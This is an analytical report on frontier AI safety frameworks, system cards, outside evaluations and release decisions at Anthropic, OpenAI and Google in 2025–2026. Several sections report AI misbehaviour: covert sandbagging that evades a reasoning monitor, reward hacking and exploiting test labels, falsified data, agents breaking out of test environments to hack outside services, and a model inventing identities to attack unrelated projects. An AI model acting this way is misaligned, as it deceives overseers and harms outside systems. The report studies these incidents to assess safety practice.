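Version 3.0 did not lower any existing protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses. Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the lost pledge.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April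 to September. The work is useful, and a public deadline may have helped to get it done. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and missing the deadline would not have delayed a model.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the official in charge of the RSP. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

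If Anthropic justifies a decision by pointing out that other developers are doing the same, it must now make disclosures and get internal approvals. Outside review is compulsory in two cases. One is when a report on a highly capable model is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. The other, which Anthropic added in April 2026, is when the Trust asks for a review. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers of heavily redacted reports publish their findings, but no reviewer can stop a release, because the final decision stays inside the company.

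The Trust's new powers tighten the policy, but another revision, in July, weakened Anthropic's commitment to share unredacted reports within the company. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

### The rivals' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way, and now also covers manipulation and models that work against their developers. In its first framework, Meta committed to hold back models it judged high-risk, and to stop developing those it judged critical, until it had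 reduced the risk. xAI's framework also sets thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure linking them to release decisions.

The table gives each company's grade for its safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and one of the faults the institute asked the company to correct.

| Developer | First framework | Grade | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | B- | Withdrew its pause commitment |
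| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | Leaders can overrule the internal safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C | Unclear which internal body can halt a release |
| Meta | February 2025 | C- | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D | Thresholds do not bind decisions |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded more strictly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic led OpenAI by only two points, 35 percent to 33, followed by Meta with 22, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 18.

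Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage for a young industry held to the standards of nuclear power. They also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 20 and 80, each would average 50 but the ceiling would be 80. For the real frameworks, the ceiling is 54 percent. Anthropic scored 20 points below that, a gap it could have closed by adopting its peers' best practices.

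Anthropic's largest lead over the median company was on having an executive responsible for risk, where it scored 75 percent and the median was zero. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds use words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no way to measure them, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitments.

These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and they predate version 3.0. Anthropic received its 34 percent while its pause commitment was still in force.

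The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and complained that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's own documents plainly show the change in its wording. OpenAI had moved before Anthropic, saying in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

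### Did the mission change the industry or only the paperwork?

A defender of Anthropic can argue that comparing frameworks in 2026 hides the mission's main effect, because rivals' frameworks exist thanks to the RSP. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose Anthropic for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety as "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's measures of success, and by that standard a shrinking safety lead over rivals counts as an achievement.

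The dates fit this account fairly well. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one five months after that. Even Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting both to write one. But others deserve credit too. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, was promoting the idea in 2023 and helped Anthropic with its version. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month they were due, so the deadline seems a more likely cause for those two than a recruit's remark about Anthropic.

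Governments have since begun to regulate safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must give their frameworks to regulators. These laws make frameworks harder to abandon, but California still lets developers write their own, so a strict promise exposes a developer to more fines than a vague one. Anthropic handles these legal duties in documents separate from the RSP, which leaves it free to soften the RSP.

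In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards more powerful AI, and that even the best practices are still woefully inadequate. SaferAI's median of 18 percent gives some support to the claim that practices are inadequate. The industry adopted mainly the form of the RSP.

The other reading is that the RSP was peripheral all along, and that Anthropic dropped the pledge as soon as it threatened to slow the company down. The 2026 rewrite supports this reading, because Anthropic kept its existing protections, added reports and goals, and removed the one unilateral promise that could have made it stop while others went ahead. The promise had not yet forced a long pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it. ASL-3 is the best counterexample, because Anthropic did build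 costly safeguards that its framework called for. But those safeguards were ready in time for the launch, so ASL-3 did not test the pledge, which covered what Anthropic would do if they were not ready.

On this evidence, the second reading better explains the pause commitment, while the first explains a good part of why rivals have frameworks. Neither settles whether the mission affects Anthropic's pace in some other way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a safety problem, so the decision seems to have come from the company's leaders and not from a threshold in the RSP. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace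 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. If Anthropic commits in that framework to slowing down under stated conditions, whatever its rivals do, it will have restored much of what it removed in February.

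## Evaluation disclosure: system cards and outside testing

A developer must decide what its tests show before it can apply a safety framework, and outsiders learn about those tests mainly from system cards. The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both published new cards in September 2026. Anthropic released cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. OpenAI released one on 3 September for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released.

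Anthropic's system cards are usually longer than OpenAI's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. But readers also need to know how hard the testers tried and whether anyone else checked their work, which they can't judge from a card's length.

### How hard the testers tried

Testers can only record what a model does, and it may be capable of more. Elicitation means trying to bring out its full ability. Testers might reword the task, give the model software tools, let it run for longer or train it further. They might also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Readers who don't know how much of this the testers did can't tell whether a model that failed a task could have done it with more elicitation.

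OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test whose score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions that are hard for anyone without specialist contacts or hands-on experience. OpenAI's warning level is 80 percent, which is what experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63 percent, but most of the shortfall came from refusals and deliberately incomplete answers. OpenAI counts those as correct when it wants an upper limit, which raises the score to 54 questions, or 90 percent. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities separately, leaves refused questions out. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures, though only the first is below the warning level.

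Elicitation matters most when the result is reassuring, because a model that fails a test may only have lacked the right tool or enough time. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as lower bounds. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has the ability to do so, even if the test was clumsy.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second model then read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the second model caught less than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same instructions.

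OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. That conclusion makes any finding that a model falls below a threshold less certain, and it was awkward for OpenAI to publish about a model it was releasing. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it underperformed in the real tests.

### Four risks in the two companies' cards

The table compares OpenAI's main findings for Astra with the closest findings from Anthropic's system cards for its recent models. Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

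| Risk | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, but below Critical | Serious enough to block certain biology tasks in Fable 5.1 |
| Cyberattacks | Critical, the top level | Serious enough to block certain cyber tasks in Fable 5.1 |
| Automation of AI research | Below High | Research at least 1.5 times as fast (Opus 5.5) |
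| Misalignment | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | No new concerning properties (Opus 5) |

For biology, OpenAI's High level means a model can give novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical means it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests to judge the Critical level. In one, Astra had to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying a protein from each of 35 mammals, and OpenAI compared the answers with unpublished laboratory results. A helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI discloses the method, score and threshold, but it chose the threshold itself, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary.

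OpenAI also disclosed a fault in a biology test that it is retiring. Each question had one right answer out of five, and the test was supposed to hide the number of right answers from the model. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

The main cyber result needs similar caution. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI suspects that memory helped. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws, which weak elicitation can't explain.

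Anthropic deals with biology and cyber risks partly by selling one model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only Fable is for general use, and it has additional safeguards against certain biology and cyber tasks. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic also avoided some of the training relevant to these tasks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* gives this as part of the reason the model is less capable at cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Avoiding the training may well make the model safer. But a low score from a model trained this way, though reassuring, still depends on how hard the testers tried to get a higher one.

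OpenAI assigns Astra to a category for its ability to automate AI research, while Anthropic estimates a speedup. The estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. These estimates are rough, but outsiders can dispute a number more easily than a category, and METR has since published its own estimate.

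In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic bases its conclusion about misalignment on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the conclusion about Opus 5.

OpenAI's evidence on misalignment is more direct. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra write the next turn of each, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they were not authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning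 setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4 percent of the time, while Astra never attacked it.

### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, with other models simulating everything on the network. Astra sometimes attacked software projects that had nothing to do with the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities, and made helpful contributions to a project to gain its developers' trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

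Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the network might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. The results may therefore overstate what Astra would do on a real network. But AISI notes that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, half the samples included a remark that it was being tested. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

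OpenAI published both sets of findings in the system card it released with Astra, although they weaken its claim that the model is better aligned. It also let SecureBio test a helpful-only version and turned off its production safeguards for the capability tests. SecureBio measured 57.8 percent on its virology test, between OpenAI's raw score of 55.8 and its refusal-adjusted score of 63.1. This gives some reassurance that OpenAI reported its biology results honestly. Access was more limited in other tests. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and AISI did not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring during long tasks.

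Anthropic has also asked outsiders to criticise its arguments. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this material again when it reviewed Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 Risk Report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A reviewer with this access can find a weak step in an argument. But the developer chooses most of the evidence, so the reviewer is less likely to come across something unexpected, like Astra's false identities.

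Whether these outsiders are independent depends on more than payment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR lives on donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. A tester that offended every developer could lose most of that access. The companies also decide how much time testers get, and often what they may publish.

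### Scores for disclosure

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for risk assessment but placed OpenAI slightly ahead for the breadth of its tests and outside testing. The later Astra system card is consistent with that judgement.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, many of which concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, not dangerous capabilities. Its 2025 results show that a company evidently doesn't need a safety mission to be transparent. IBM, which sells AI to businesses and does not claim a safety mission, scored 95 out of 100, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The order of those five fits the idea that a safety mission makes a company more open, but Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI looks small next to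 IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic.

Neither index gives much credit for admitting mistakes, which Anthropic has done at some length. It introduced biological-weapons filters in May 2025, but disclosed in a 2026 Risk Report that they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages.

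This is a bad lapse in the safeguards that count most in favour of Anthropic's framework, but the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful. After reading the 186-page August edition, he says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

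### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power and results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One input was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence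 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about a fifth. Anthropic's staff gave far larger estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

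METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A developer writes a system card for a model it is launching, so the card can leave out progress on unreleased models, which matter most for judging how quickly AI is speeding up its own development.

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Because readers cannot weigh those interpretations themselves, they have to rely on METR's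 judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also give rivals a roadmap, making the risks worse. Both points are plausible, and a safety-minded company should hesitate to publish details that would help others develop AI faster.

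The missing evidence is directly relevant to whether Anthropic has reached the doubling in speed that would cross the RSP's research threshold. METR's central estimate is almost exactly a doubling, but its range extends well above and below that, and the redactions limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the RSP.

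### Whether Anthropic still discloses more

The November assessment covers only Anthropic. METR's nearest work on OpenAI was narrower. It evaluated one of OpenAI's coding models before release in 2025, and in August 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. That put the four companies on roughly equal terms, and METR noted few redactions that mattered. None of this work involved eleven weeks inside OpenAI studying the speed of its research. (McCandlish says the assessment is also separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has pledged to host.)

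Anthropic still discloses more, but mainly about itself as a company. It has let outsiders study its pace of research, quantified the speedup, and published long reports that include its own failures. A similar lead is hard to find in what it discloses about individual models. The equal grades for risk assessment suggest no large gap on biological and cyber tests, and OpenAI works with a wider range of outside testers. On misalignment, OpenAI is about as candid as one could reasonably expect in its card for Astra, where it acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

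Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion about the company's pace, but redacted the details that would have helped competitors. A company concerned only with its commercial position would have redacted the same details, so the redactions don't show which of McCandlish's two reasons mattered more.

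## Release pace: the decisions on Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

METR measured how quickly Anthropic improves its models internally, not how often it releases them. Release dates are public, so they are easier to compare across companies. But a developer can also show restraint by limiting who gets a model, or by stopping work when something goes wrong, and a count of releases misses both.

### How often each company releases a flagship

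The table includes a model if it was in the most capable tier its developer sold at the time and was available to ordinary customers. It excludes cheaper tiers such as Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash, coding-only versions, and models available only to chosen partners. Claude Opus counts until June 2026, when Anthropic put a new tier, Fable, above it. Each date is the day general access began or, for GPT-6 Astra, the day OpenAI started rolling it out.

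| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | |
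| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | | |
| Median gap: 70 days | Median gap: 66.5 days | Median gap: 164.5 days |

The median of Anthropic's seven gaps between releases is 70 days, the time between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The release dates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are approximate, but the medians are the same wherever those dates fall between the neighbouring releases.

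Anthropic is therefore not slower than OpenAI in any way that matters. A difference of three and a half days means nothing with so few releases, and a looser rule would shorten Anthropic's median. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Counting that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong mid-tier model from September 2025, would reduce the median to 55 days. (A looser rule would probably shorten OpenAI's too.)

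Google is much slower than either, though two gaps are too few for a meaningful median. The long wait between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon seems to have come from a product decision. Google had planned to release a Gemini 3.5 Pro but chose to concentrate on Gemini 4 instead, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Of the three companies, Google has the weakest safety mission and released flagships least often, apparently for reasons that had little to do with safety.

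Frequent releases aren't necessarily careless. OpenAI has long argued that regular, small steps give people time to adapt to more capable models, and a developer that released two years of progress at once might do more harm. The count doesn't measure the size of each release. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, yet the table omits Mythos Preview because the public could not buy it.

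### Who gets the model

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important systems before attackers had anything similar. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a wider release.

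About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. On the same day, it launched Mythos 5, the version without Fable's extra safeguards, but kept it restricted.

A shortage of computing power could explain part of the April decision, since large models are expensive to run and a company that can't serve everyone has to ration access. But a shortage doesn't explain the arrangement that followed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are otherwise identical. If capacity were the limit, Anthropic would have had to ration Fable as well.

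Liability is a better rival explanation. A developer whose model helped someone break into a hospital could expect lawsuits whether or not it had a safety mission. Fear of lawsuits and a safety mission would both lead a company to restrict the dangerous version, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company was suspending access to both models. The suspension followed a government order and ended in July. Anthropic apologised to its customers and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so the suspension is evidence about the law rather than about the company's own caution.

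OpenAI and Google made similar choices later in the year. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began the rollout on 3 September with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, first to governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind Program. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised a wider release soon, and the model reached everyone else 13 days after its introduction.

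Anthropic held back its flagship earlier than these two rivals did, and for longer than Google did. This is modest evidence that the mission affected whom Anthropic sells to, which is part of its core strategy. The evidence isn't stronger because Anthropic may also have been the first to have a model that needed to be held back. OpenAI and Anthropic also dealt with a voluntary federal review process. The government has not published the details of that process, so outsiders can't tell how much of any delay it caused.

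Anthropic has kept restricting access to Mythos since the original alarm passed. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Mythos 5.2, the November version, is open only to organisations that Anthropic has approved for cybersecurity or life-sciences work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks harmless requests about 55 percent less often than its predecessor. This makes the safeguards less of a burden on sales but doesn't necessarily weaken them, because a better filter can let through more harmless requests without letting through more dangerous ones.

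Anthropic also has a model that it does not plan to sell. Its August Risk Report calls the model "Model 2" and describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use both models heavily for coding and generating data. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

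Anthropic doesn't claim to be showing restraint by not releasing Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised to sell, or that Anthropic may worry about the harm it could do or about speeding up other developers. That last worry has some basis. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because others train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own research, adopt Anthropic's ideas and invest more once they see what is possible.

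Keeping Model 2 inside the company would reduce some of these effects, but it would also give Anthropic a research tool that its competitors lack. Withholding a model helps slow the whole field only if its developer doesn't use it to build the next one faster.

### Stopping when something goes wrong

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain why their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. Anthropic's models could reach the internet because of a fault in an outside company's test environment. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Mythos 5 took further unauthorised actions.

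Most of the pauses that year involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. An environment is a task together with its tools and scoring. A badly designed environment can reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic and OpenAI worry that the model will then misbehave elsewhere.

| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | Main reason |
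|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Faults in the environments |
| OpenAI, July to August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber tests, for unreleased models | Several weeks for the RL environments | Unauthorised access during tests |
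| OpenAI, September to October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the jobs one by one before letting them resume. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it made the announcement, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

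As part of this restraint, OpenAI introduced new security requirements, which it says caused great cost and delays to its research. It also introduced monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being watched. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls this a substantial compute tax and thinks investors might have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company.

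OpenAI had several reasons to stop that don't depend on a mission. Its agents had just attacked other organisations, which exposed it to legal claims, and its framework already required safeguards while a model at the Critical level was being developed. It was also losing staff, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). He also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

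A shortage of computing power is the least convincing explanation. A pause can free chips for paying customers, which makes it easier to accept, but the new monitoring increased OpenAI's need for chips.

Anthropic had taken a different public position. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it argued in its Risk Report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. In the Risk Report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

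On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by then, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

The post describes changes from the previous month. If the RL pause began after the disclosure of 30 July and lasted at least three weeks, it must have been in force on 14 August. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic had denied needing a general pause and had carried out a partial one, and the Risk Report covered events only up to mid-July. But readers of the mid-August coverage would have thought that OpenAI was stopping some of its training and Anthropic was not. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training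 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the disclosure as news that Anthropic had done the same as its rival. A delay of two weeks or more in telling the public is awkward for Anthropic, because its lead over OpenAI consists largely of disclosure.

Some of the work Anthropic described on 31 August counts in its favour. In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. The model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. During the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug taught the model to copy examples of bad behaviour that it was meant only to report. Anthropic found that fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but still restarted training from a point before the error.

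By spring, Anthropic was producing new RL environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models and rebuilt its review system. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and put each one back only after fixing it. In the same period, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

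None of this can have been a response to the incidents that became public in July, or an attempt to avoid lawsuits over them. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do it. Better security protected Mythos, which was valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal, and models that cheat are worse products. The effort also had little visible effect on release pace, as Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in under two months that spring.

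To see what might have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations, this model was prone to breaking out of its test environment and attacking other systems. It would also give advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models, and the same model before the extra training, did not misbehave to the same degree.

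Anthropic concludes that its spring effort may have prevented worse incidents. The experiment supports the claim that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, though training made up of flawed environments is an extreme case. It also shows why speed matters, since an environment used in training before anyone has properly checked it can produce such behaviour.

In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic uses these audits to help decide whether a model is ready, so its release decisions that spring relied partly on tests that missed a serious problem. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

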